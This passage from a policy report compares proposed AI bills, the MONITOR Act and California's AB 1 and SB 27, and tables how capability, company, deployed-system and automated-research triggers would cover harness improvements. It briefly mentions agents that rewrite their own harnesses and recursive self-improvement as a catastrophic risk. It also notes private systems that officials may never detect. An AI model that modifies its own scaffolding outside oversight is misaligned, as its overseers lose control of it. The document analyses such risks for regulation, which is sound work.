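| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Releasing an advanced model | Only if a model in a new harness counts as a new release |
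| AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December | Training a frontier model, with heavier duties above $100 million in yearly research spending | No |
| SB 27 | Introduced on 7 December | Being one of the leading developers, with limits on compute for self-improvement | No |

AB 1 keeps a compute threshold but, according to Mowshowitz, lowers it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This matches the tenfold safety buffer from the previous section, though lawmakers may have chosen it for other reasons. The bill would cover more models in California, but not the hypothetical model at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so covered developers might have to include agents that rewrite their own harnesses in their risk assessments.

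Neither California bill will move quickly. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and lawmakers may change the definitions before any vote.

### The three companies under each trigger

Current laws treat the following three companies very differently, although none of them does any further training. The answers below are for a well-drafted rule of each kind, not for any particular bill.

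| Trigger | A company builds a strong agent on a rented model | A company optimizes a harness around an open-weight model below the thresholds | A laboratory improves the harness of its own covered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Covered if someone tests the agent and it reaches the limit | Covered on the same terms, but officials may never learn of a private harness | Covered if the laboratory or an evaluator repeats the test in the new harness |
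| Company | Covered only if the company is large and the rule counts spending on harnesses | Not covered if the company is small | Covered, with no need to decide whether the harness modifies the model |
| Deployed system | Covered if the agent adds a dangerous ability or meets a test based on users, autonomy or sector | Covered on the same terms, but a company that keeps the system to itself is hard to find | Covered if the laboratory puts the new system into use and the rule includes internal use |
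| Automated research | Not covered, because the work looks like ordinary customer use | Not covered unless the rule extends beyond leading laboratories | Probably counted as research, but too small for a limit on compute shares to matter |
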